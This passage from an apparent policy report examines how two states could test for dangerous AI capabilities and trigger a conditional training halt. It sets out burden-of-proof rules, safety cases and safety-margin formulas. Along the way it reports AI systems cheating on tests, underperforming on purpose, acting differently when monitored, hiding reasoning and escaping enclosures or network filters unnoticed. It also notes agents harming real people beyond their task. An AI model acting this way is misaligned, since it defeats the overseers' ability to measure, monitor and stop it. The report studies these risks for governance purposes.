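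Tasks that are easier to score give a very different impression. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Fable 5 did best, though it made no progress on Epoch AI's task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) attribute gaps like this partly to benchmarks favouring work that is easy to grade, and partly to developers sometimes training their models for the benchmarks. On a set of Epoch AI's own everyday tasks, such as planning research projects, the two best models averaged 65% of the marks.

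In November METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had judged in August that its doubling threshold was not met, but wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

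In October, Epoch AI found that AI was far from automating AI research, and in November METR found that AI had perhaps doubled the pace of that research. These results are compatible because, as METR has pointed out, AI can greatly speed up research before it automates all of it. The models in the two experiments were also older than those Anthropic was using by November.

The condition in A and B requires a model to work unaided, and the experimental evidence suggests that no tested model can. But the acceleration that the condition was meant to prevent may already have begun. Inspectors would need a company's internal records to detect it, and even with deep access, METR could not rule out either a modest speed-up or a tripling.

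### Breaking into Zero Energy

Cybersecurity tests give better evidence that a capability is present, because testers can set up something close to the real task. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and, unlike its earlier simulations, no weakness planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

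Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. The typical time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the typical cost fell from $429 to $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Success of this kind is strong evidence that the capability is present, because the models could not have memorised a route that nobody had planted, and breaking into a defended network is very close to the harm in question. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. However, the definition of Critical requires "many" hardened systems, and all twelve runs were against one network. The runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy at least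 78% of the time. They don't give a success rate against banks or power stations, which have different software and their own staff watching for intruders.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This is probably the right choice for a halt on training, because the agreement is about what the model can do, and a thief who copied it might remove the safeguards.

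GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative than the Astra models' successes. If attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of breaking in on each one would fail ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, and the testers might well report that it lacks the ability. An attacker who ran it 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000.

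Scores like these did not translate directly into attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were mostly combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Most of that harm therefore did not require the skill that Zero Energy measures.

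Realistic tests also carry risks. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These restrictions were clearly necessary, but a model with limited internet access may do worse than it would if a criminal were using it. A treaty's testers would face the same trade-off with every dangerous capability they wanted to measure realistically.

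### Models that notice the test

A score is also misleading if the model acts differently because it is being tested. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A company that trained or instructed its model to underperform would be a separate problem.

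AISI's report of 2 December 2026 found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This undermines the assumption that a model's behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't establish that any model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think it is becoming infeasible to conceal one from capable models. They accept that the disclosure may have affected the results.

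Cheating inflates scores. AISI has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and it treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its detection methods may miss some cases.

Testers often check for both problems by reading a model's written reasoning, where it may mention that it suspects a test or is about to take a shortcut. How well this works is one part of monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, 2 December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

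凤凰网 gives the main measurements:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how common this is in ordinary use.
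- **Escaping a simulated enclosure.** Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest enclosure without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because AISI told the models to try, these results measure their ability to escape and give little evidence of how likely they are to try without being told.

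This means a halt agreement can rely less on failed tests over time as evidence that a capability is absent, even if the tests don't change. When a model writes out most of its thinking, testers who see it fail can check whether it tried and where it went wrong. If it can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything, they have much less to check.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes a prediction by the researcher Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Once developers can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, they have to rely on safeguards, as OpenAI already does for its Critical models. Those safeguards depend partly on monitoring, which AISI finds is getting harder.

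### Repeated, independent and secret tests

Repeating a test reduces the role of luck, but mainly if the tasks vary. Ten more runs against Zero Energy would give a more precise success rate for that network but show almost nothing about others. A and B would learn more by spending the same effort on three runs against each of several networks. Repeating the tests months later, with the best tools then available, would also catch abilities that the first round failed to bring out.

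Independent testers help because they make different mistakes and have less reason to want a particular answer. But their independence helps little unless they have the version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power for many attempts, and permission to train the model further on the task. Two teams that test a restricted public product will probably miss the same ability.

Keeping a test secret keeps its answers out of the training data, but Epoch AI's experience shows how soon this protection can end. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is also public now, so future models may know its findings. A government is also unlikely to idle its data centres because of a test it has never seen. A and B could each write half the tasks, deposit sealed copies before testing starts, and open them to both sides if a result is disputed. They would then have to replace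 any tasks they had opened.

None of this helps if the task is a poor proxy for the capability. Ten independent teams could give a model the same secret biology quiz and still not know whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Better proxies take a lot of work to build and may not stay useful for long. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and the Astra models gained access the first time it tested them there.

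## How much proof should be required

Suppose testers have done all they can with State B's new model, and the two governments still don't know whether it can do a researcher's work. To decide what to do, they need a rule for who must make the case, those who say the model is dangerous or those who say it is safe (the burden of proof), and a rule for how sure the deciding body must be (the standard of proof).

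These are separate choices. Say the best estimate is a 30% chance that the model has the capability:

| Rule | Estimate of 30% | No usable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critics must show that danger is more likely than not | Training continues | Training continues |
| Critics must show at least a 5% chance of danger | Halt | Training continues |
| Developer must show that safety is more likely than not | Training continues | Halt |
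| Developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1% | Halt | Halt |

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody has tested the model or the evidence is too poor to support an estimate. Once there is an estimate, the standard of proof matters more. A treaty that makes developers prove safety can still be lax if it sets a very low standard.

### Showing danger or showing safety

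Luca Righetti's *dangerous capability tests should be harder* assumes that somebody will have to demonstrate danger well enough to convince sceptics. Pausing hurts the company and everyone who would have benefited from its models. Righetti quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think justification matters most when a policy imposes large burdens and distributes them unevenly. A halt would do both, and it would hurt a company about to overtake its rivals much more than one with nothing new to train.

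*Shifting the burden of proof* takes the opposing view, that developers should have to provide evidence of safety themselves. It objects that when testers find nothing, people assume the model is safe. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, raises the same objection to company scaling policies, which let development continue until auditors find a dangerous capability. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that a project is safe before starting it.

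Miotti would apply that rule to AI training above a certain amount of compute. A developer might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If nobody can meet the burden of proof, the rule amounts to a moratorium from the day the treaty takes effect. Miotti might not mind, since the same paper proposes banning the largest training runs outside a single international laboratory. States A and B, however, were trying to agree on a rule that leaves training unrestricted until a condition is met.

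The two positions that Scholefield and colleagues set against each other partly answer different questions. Righetti asks what would persuade a government to do something painful, and Miotti asks what the law should demand of companies. Even if the law puts the burden of proof on developers, someone has to persuade politicians to pass it and then to enforce it against their own country's industry.

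The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. State B's company holds the training records and employs the people who built the model, while State A sees only what it is given. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to keep good records, because gaps would count against it. It would benefit from keeping poor records if State A had to prove danger.

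### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to meet such a burden of proof, a structured argument called a safety case. Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies could follow design rules without thinking through the safety of a whole system. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

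A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate for a frontier model:

- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** the model cannot cause serious harm even if it tries, because it lacks each ability on a list of red lines.
- **Evidence:** test results, reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model, and forecasts of what better tools would add.
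- **Scope:** the case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools. After that the developer has to write a new one.

The objective sets the standard of proof, which in this example is too demanding for a clean record to meet. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accident, so the proof has to come mostly from argument.

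Developers can make four kinds of argument, which Buhl and colleagues take from *Safety Cases* (2024). They can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Only inability arguments have reasonably established methods, and they fail once a model has the dangerous capability, which is when a conditional halt matters most.

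The alternatives need evidence that researchers don't yet know how to produce. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to check their intentions directly. According to one expert who spoke to Transformer, the claim becomes that the AI can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard".

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest a useful experiment in which researchers train some models to follow instructions and others to follow them only when somebody seems to be watching. The developer then has to tell them apart by examining their internals, using only situations in which all the models behave identically. At the time, the paper found no research on model internals that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

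Continuing to train is harder to justify than releasing a finished model, because the developer has to forecast what the next run will produce. Buhl and colleagues recommend building a safety case gradually during development, which would let reviewers look at it several times before training ends. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for rarely treating them as tools for a system's whole life. That is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who call a safety case "a living document", although their main example is a decision about release.

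Safety cases also have critics in older industries, who think such cases give a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues accept that an adequate case for advanced AI may be impossible to write for now. They see this as a reason not to deploy the system, and think developers should still have to write a case.

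### Numerical limits on risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much risk is tolerable and developers demonstrate that they are below that level. This is a sensible division of labour, but the limits that people have suggested are very far apart:

| Source | Limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 0.002% a year | Loss of control |
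| Buhl and colleagues (illustration) | 0.00001% a year | An event with at least 1,000 deaths |
| Wasil and colleagues (illustration) | 0.001%, with no period given | Biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control |
| Lifland and colleagues (example) | 1% a month, or about 11% a year | Existential catastrophe |

The yearly risk that Lifland and colleagues use as an example is more than 5,000 times the Observatory's limit. The gap reflects different aims as well as different judgements. The Observatory describes a level of risk that society might accept, while Lifland and colleagues have in mind a country still racing against another. Wasil and colleagues give no period for their limit, and a risk of 0.001% per month is twelve times as much as 0.001% per year.

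Miotti cites nuclear power as a precedent, as does Wasil's group. Designers of American reactors must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but a language model has no comparable list of parts.

Even the nuclear figures are easy to misread. Miotti describes a requirement that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby. According to a footnote by Wasil and colleagues, the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks that people already face. If residents have a 1 in 500 yearly risk of dying of cancer, for example, the reactor may add at most 1 in 500,000 to that risk. A treaty would need to specify the harm, the period and the baseline for its percentage to be meaningful.

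### Weighing a needless halt against a missed one

A and B can also derive a standard of proof from what they stand to lose. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous capability is present, *C* the cost of a needless halt, and *B* the benefit of a warranted halt minus the cost of the halt itself.

If the states halt, they gain *B* with probability *p* and lose *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Halting is worthwhile on average when

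*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

The threshold is 50% if the benefit of a warranted halt (*B*) equals the harm of a needless one (*C*), 10% if *B* is nine times *C*, and 1% if *B* is 99 times *C*.

Carlsmith's figures for the harm of delay show how a ratio like 99 could arise. Suppose that when the capability is present, further training carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a one-year halt would reduce this to 10%. The halt removes ten percentage points of risk, but for civilisation as a whole the delay adds about 0.1 points of risk from other causes. The net benefit is 9.9 points, 99 times the harm of delay. For the average person alive today, who loses 0.75 points by waiting a year, the threshold is 7.5%. People who agree about the danger can therefore want different standards of proof, depending on whether they care more about civilisation as a whole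 or about people alive today.

### What a test result changes

Now suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
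|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80/170, or about 47% |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 20/830, or about 2.4% |

With a threshold of 1%, the states should halt even after a negative result. The test can't change the decision, so their conditional halt has become unconditional. With a threshold of 50%, they would keep training even after a positive result. This test is useful only if the threshold lies between 2.4% and 47%.

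Defenders of a 1% standard can accept this result, because halting for every model gains more than halting only after positive results. In units of *C*, halting only after positive results gains 80 × 99 − 90 = 7,830. Halting for all 1,000 models gains 100 × 99 − 900 = 9,000, even though nine out of ten of those halts are needless. But this agreement could hardly be called a conditional halt, and a government that signed it expecting to train until something went wrong would feel cheated.

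Better testing could make the condition meaningful again. With the same false alarm rate, a test that caught about 92% of dangerous models would bring the risk after a negative result below 1%. A second negative result from a test as good as the original would also do this, provided the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. The second test would catch 16 of the 20 dangerous models that the first missed, leaving 4 among the 733 models that passed both, or 0.5%. If both teams missed the capability for the same reason, such as weak elicitation, the second result would add little.

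The states also have to agree on the starting probability. If State B thinks it was 2%, a negative result reduces it to about 0.45%, so by its calculation training may continue. State A, which began at 10%, wants to halt, even though both states accept the same test result and the same standard. It would be safer for the treaty to list the results that trigger a halt, and for the negotiators to use calculations like these to write the list.

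### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured the starting probability or the error rates, and nobody can measure *B* and *C* in a way that both states would have to accept. The answer depends heavily on these guesses, so people can choose values that support what they already wanted. Someone who counts all future generations can make *B* so large that the slightest suspicion justifies a halt, while someone who thinks a halt would let a dictatorship dominate the world can make *C* so large that almost no amount of evidence could justify one.

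This is a good reason not to let officials calculate a percentage when they have to decide on a halt and treat it as a finding. But it isn't a reason to avoid the comparison, because a standard expressed in words implies the same comparison less openly. A government that requires danger to be "more likely than not" is treating a needless halt as just as bad as a warranted one is good, which is a strange position for anyone who has signed a treaty to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to halt at a 0.1% chance of danger should be willing to say that a warranted halt does about a thousand times as much good as a needless one does harm.

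The formula also leaves out the option of waiting briefly to learn more. In practice, this option may matter more than the exact threshold, since companies have already had to act on dangers they could neither confirm nor rule out.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that Opus 4 met its basic threshold for help with weapons, but applied the stronger standard because it "could not rule out the need" for it.

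Anthropic's policy already put the burden on showing safety, since a model could stay under the weaker standard only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and did not come close to the threshold, so the rule could distinguish between models, at least at that point.

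The decision was relatively easy. Anthropic had chosen to prepare the protections for its next top model before it knew whether they would be needed, partly to get practice. The protections required a moderate amount of extra computation and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the model as High in biology and chemistry. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

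The test results were mixed. The model scored below the median expert on repairing faulty laboratory procedures. It failed all 15 hard virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, but answered 4 of 10 very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. Experts who tried it said that novices would still need practical skills, and that its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced users by months.

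OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sensible answer to the problem of comparing each model only with the last. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", despite the uncertainty. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the classification as an example for other developers.

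### Would the same rule work for a halt?

"Cannot be ruled out" worked as a standard in these cases largely because needless safeguards did little harm. Suppose that catching a real danger prevents 1,000 units of harm, whether by safeguards or by a halt. If needless safeguards do 1 unit of harm, they are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If a needless halt does 100 units, the threshold is about 10%. A 5% chance of danger would then justify the safeguards but not the halt. The precautionary decisions of 2025 are therefore weak evidence that governments should stop training on the same degree of doubt.

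The companies also didn't have to convince anyone else. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026, when it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. The company could add safeguards anyway, but it found that its uncertainty made a "weak external case for taking multilateral action". That is a serious problem for a conditional halt, which is itself a multilateral action.

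A halt under this rule would also be hard to end. Each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so once a company can't rule out a danger, it will rarely be able to rule it out for later models. OpenAI described GPT-5 in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent a month earlier. If A and B had agreed to halt as soon as nobody could rule out significant help with biological weapons, they would have stopped in May 2025 at the latest, and they might still be waiting for evidence that let them resume.

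Severe consequences also discourage companies from admitting doubt. GovAI reports that under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the higher thresholds could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. A company has even more reason to sound confident if it knows that admitting uncertainty will halt the whole industry.

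The rule would be better used to halt training briefly while researchers gather evidence. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question about biology, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A short halt would prevent this, since no newer model would appear during the trial. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August 2026, when it treated doubt as enough reason for a limited pause while it found out more.

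A and B could adopt two standards along these lines. Evaluators could trigger a halt of a few weeks by showing only a serious possibility of danger. During the halt, a separate team would run further tests, and the developer would have to make a case for resuming. In the worked example, a second test after a negative result would split the 830 models into two groups. The 733 that tested negative again would have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and could resume training under the 1% standard. The other 97 would have a chance of about 16% and would stay halted. Most of those 97 would still be harmless, but the other 733 would have been halted only briefly. This depends on a second test that fails for different reasons from the first and takes no more than a few weeks. Evaluators can't yet complete such a test that quickly for biology.

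## What stops, how fast, and how early the trigger must be set

Suppose evaluators have shown a serious possibility that State B's new model can do a researcher's work, and an order to halt goes out in both countries. The order has to list the work that must end. If the list is too short, the dangerous work carries on in another form, but a list that is too long also stops useful work, including some of the safety research that the halt was supposed to make time for. The two states also need to have set the trigger at a low enough level of capability, because models keep improving while officials test, argue and give instructions.

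### From one training run to all AI research

The narrowest halt stops only the model that met the trigger, as in the 2025 text of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. OpenAI did this voluntarily after one of its agents reached the public internet from a closed training environment on 20 September 2026. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the company wrote, "We will not resume training this particular model." That is a reasonable response to a single model that has gone wrong, but it does much less to stop the capability from appearing in other models. State B's company can start a new run with the same data and methods, and a company in State A may be a few weeks from the same result.

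A and B could instead stop every run of the same class, if they can define the class. A definition based on ability is harder to evade than one based on technical design, which developers can escape by changing the design. OpenAI already uses ability this way internally. Since August, it has required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning, and for tests that involve tools, on all "models of Sol capability or higher". Sol is the GPT-5.6 model that came before Astra. A treaty could also name a benchmark model and stop any run likely to match it. However, developers would have to predict a model's ability before they finish training it, and they may underestimate it, by mistake or on purpose.

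Inspectors don't need that prediction if the halt covers all training above a certain amount of compute. But small, efficient runs would continue, and so would later-stage training of existing models. GPT-5 did better than its predecessor with less compute largely because of later-stage training, so a company could use the halt to improve its current models considerably. The states could set a separate, much lower limit for later-stage training. That limit would also restrict safety work, since developers use the same methods to correct a model's bad behaviour and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. If the states exempt safety training, inspectors will have to judge whether a given run is making the model safer, more capable or both.

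Even if all training stops, the company can use thousands of copies of the model that caused the halt to invent training methods and test them in experiments below the size limit. Its next model would be half designed when the halt ended. For the condition that A and B chose, this is the most dangerous use of the model, and a halt on training alone does not prevent it.

Enforcing a ban on using the model to build its successor requires checking how employees use it. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to recognise when a model is helping with AI research, though getting the rules right would take some trial and error. They would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give them up if including them made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. Human researchers could still work with older models under such a ban.

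The widest proposed halt is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. Governments could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would give auditors one fairly simple rule to check. Companies could keep selling their products, but safety research that needs chips would also stop. Customers could also use the products for AI research, so governments would have to monitor for that.

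Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a domestic pause like this almost immediately. They are less confident about two rival states, which might find it hard to verify each other's compliance at short notice. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. If the two states have already worked out how to verify a halt, they can therefore make it narrower.

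Switching off a model that the public uses is harder than stopping a training run. Stan cites Bloomberg reporting that companies spread large models across data centres in many countries, so that the service survives if one site fails, and that a company may not control every site. This is another reason to leave existing products alone unless they are the danger. For a trigger based on automated AI research, A and B would probably want every company in both countries to stop large training runs, later-stage training of the best models, and the use of those models to design new ones.

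### Calculating the safety margin

The safety margin between the trigger and the level of serious harm must cover the progress that developers make before the halt takes hold, plus an allowance for tests that understate what a model can do. If the parties measure capability on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, then

*margin* = *gT* + *zσ*

where

- *g* is the growth in capability, in points per month;
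- *T* is the number of months needed to detect the capability, decide on a halt and stop;
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurement error;
- *z* depends on how confident the parties want to be, and is 1.645 for 95% confidence that the error will not use up more than its share of the margin.

Say capability grows by 1.5 points a month and a halt takes four months: two to test the model, one to settle the finding and declare a halt, and one to confirm that everybody has stopped. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the truth. Then

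*margin* = 1.5 × 4 + 1.645 × 3 = 6 + 4.9 = 10.9,

or about 11 points. If growth doubles to 3 points a month, the first term becomes 12 and the margin about 17.

Suppose A and B had believed that a model scoring 165 could automate AI research. They would have set the trigger at 154, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, an average rise of 1.2 points a month, which is slightly slower than the growth rate in the example. But Astra did not fully match the human method in Epoch AI's October experiment. On that evidence, 165 was too low, and the two states would have halted ten months before the release of a model that still could not automate AI research.

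The danger level is itself an estimate, which the formula ignores. If A and B think their estimate of 165 has a standard deviation of 5 points, this combines with the independent 3-point test error to give √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 points, and the margin rises from 11 to about 16. A better estimate of the danger level would reduce the margin more than better tests would.

For a given danger level, the states can shrink the margin by measuring more accurately or acting faster. Halving the measurement error reduces it by about 2.5 points, and cutting a month from the delay reduces it by 1.5. But the error term covers only random mistakes. If testers consistently fail to draw out a model's best performance, or the model underperforms on purpose, every score will be too low and the states will need a larger margin.

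Real progress also comes in steps. Suppose each new model scores 8 points higher than the last and is tested only when finished. If one model scores 1 point below the trigger, the next scores 7 points above it. With a margin of 11 points, that leaves only 4, which is less than the 6 that the delay alone requires. Testing models several times during training makes the steps smaller.

The scope of the halt also affects the margin. The calculation assumes that progress ends after four months, but under a narrow halt some progress continues. If permitted work such as building better tools still adds half a point a month, a six-month halt needs 3 extra points of margin and a two-year halt needs 12. States that want a narrow halt must set the trigger earlier or keep the halt short.

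### When AI speeds up AI research

Steady growth is a poor assumption for the capability A and B are worried about, because a model that helps researchers work faster brings the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. If the old pace was 1.5 points a month, the speed-ups of 1.3 to 3 times in METR's November study imply a margin of 13 to 23 points.

If the rate of growth itself doubles every *d* months, the progress made during the delay is no longer *gT* but

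*g* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1).

With the same starting pace and measurement error as before, the margins come out as follows:

| Growth in capability | 2 months' delay | 4 months' delay | 8 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 1.5 points a month | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Steady, 3 points a month | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| Starts at 1.5, doubles every 4 months | 9 | 14 | 31 |
| Starts at 1.5, doubles every 2 months | 9 | 18 | 70 |

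The bottom row is an extreme case that nobody has observed, but it shows how a conditional halt could fail. With an eight-month delay, the trigger for a danger at 165 would have to be set at 95, far below the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the condition would have been met before anyone signed the agreement. With a two-month delay, the same growth needs a margin of only 9 points, so deciding quickly matters far more when progress is accelerating.

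The parties are also likely to misjudge the pace at first. In the early months of acceleration, growth that doubles every two months differs so little from growth that doubles every four that measurement errors of 3 points make the two hard to tell apart. By the time the parties can distinguish them, most of the margin may be gone.

Lifland and colleagues avoid some of this by tying the start of restrictions to a milestone. They are confident that the government should slow development aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. For illustration, they suppose that AI developed at full speed would beat top human experts at virtually every intellectual task 18 months later. A four-month delay would use up more than a fifth of that period, though probably the safer part, since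 they expect most of the risk towards the end.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's stops in 2026 give some idea of how long detecting, deciding and stopping take. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item. Some resumed fairly soon under new controls, and some needed further changes.

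On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. After the pause, the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, so that researchers could check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until they met stricter security rules, with safety work first in the queue. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

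OpenAI also introduced a rule that its monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). This is halting on suspicion on a small scale, and it works because pausing one run for an afternoon does little harm.

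The incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan gives the times:

- About 12 minutes after the first successful question, an alert went off.
- Three minutes later, a member of staff acknowledged it.
- The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't.
- About two and a half hours after the alert, staff ended the run by hand.

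If the August rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended within half an hour, so the stop was about two hours late. Detection was quick, but the failure came afterward, at what should have been the easiest stage.

OpenAI then widened the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a model to produce output. The pause would last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, but barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research announced that they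 had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their findings are a good argument for having outsiders test the repairs before a halt ends, though they don't prove that OpenAI resumed too early.

The company has since built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system breaks down. This should prevent another delay like the one in September. The system covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from output it produces, but pretraining mostly doesn't involve producing output, so the 35 seconds may not apply there.

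The difference between 35 seconds and two and a half hours hardly matters for the safety margin, because at 1.5 points a month, capability grows by only about 0.005 points in two and a half hours. Fast switches are important for containing an agent that is already doing damage. The months in the formula come from testing a model and agreeing on the result. After finding that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that it was. OpenAI did not need a foreign government to agree, so four months for two rival states seems, if anything, optimistic.

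None of these pauses applied to other companies. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It has learned to stop for a week or two to fix a security problem, but a halt triggered by a model's capabilities would be different because there may be nothing to fix.

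### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

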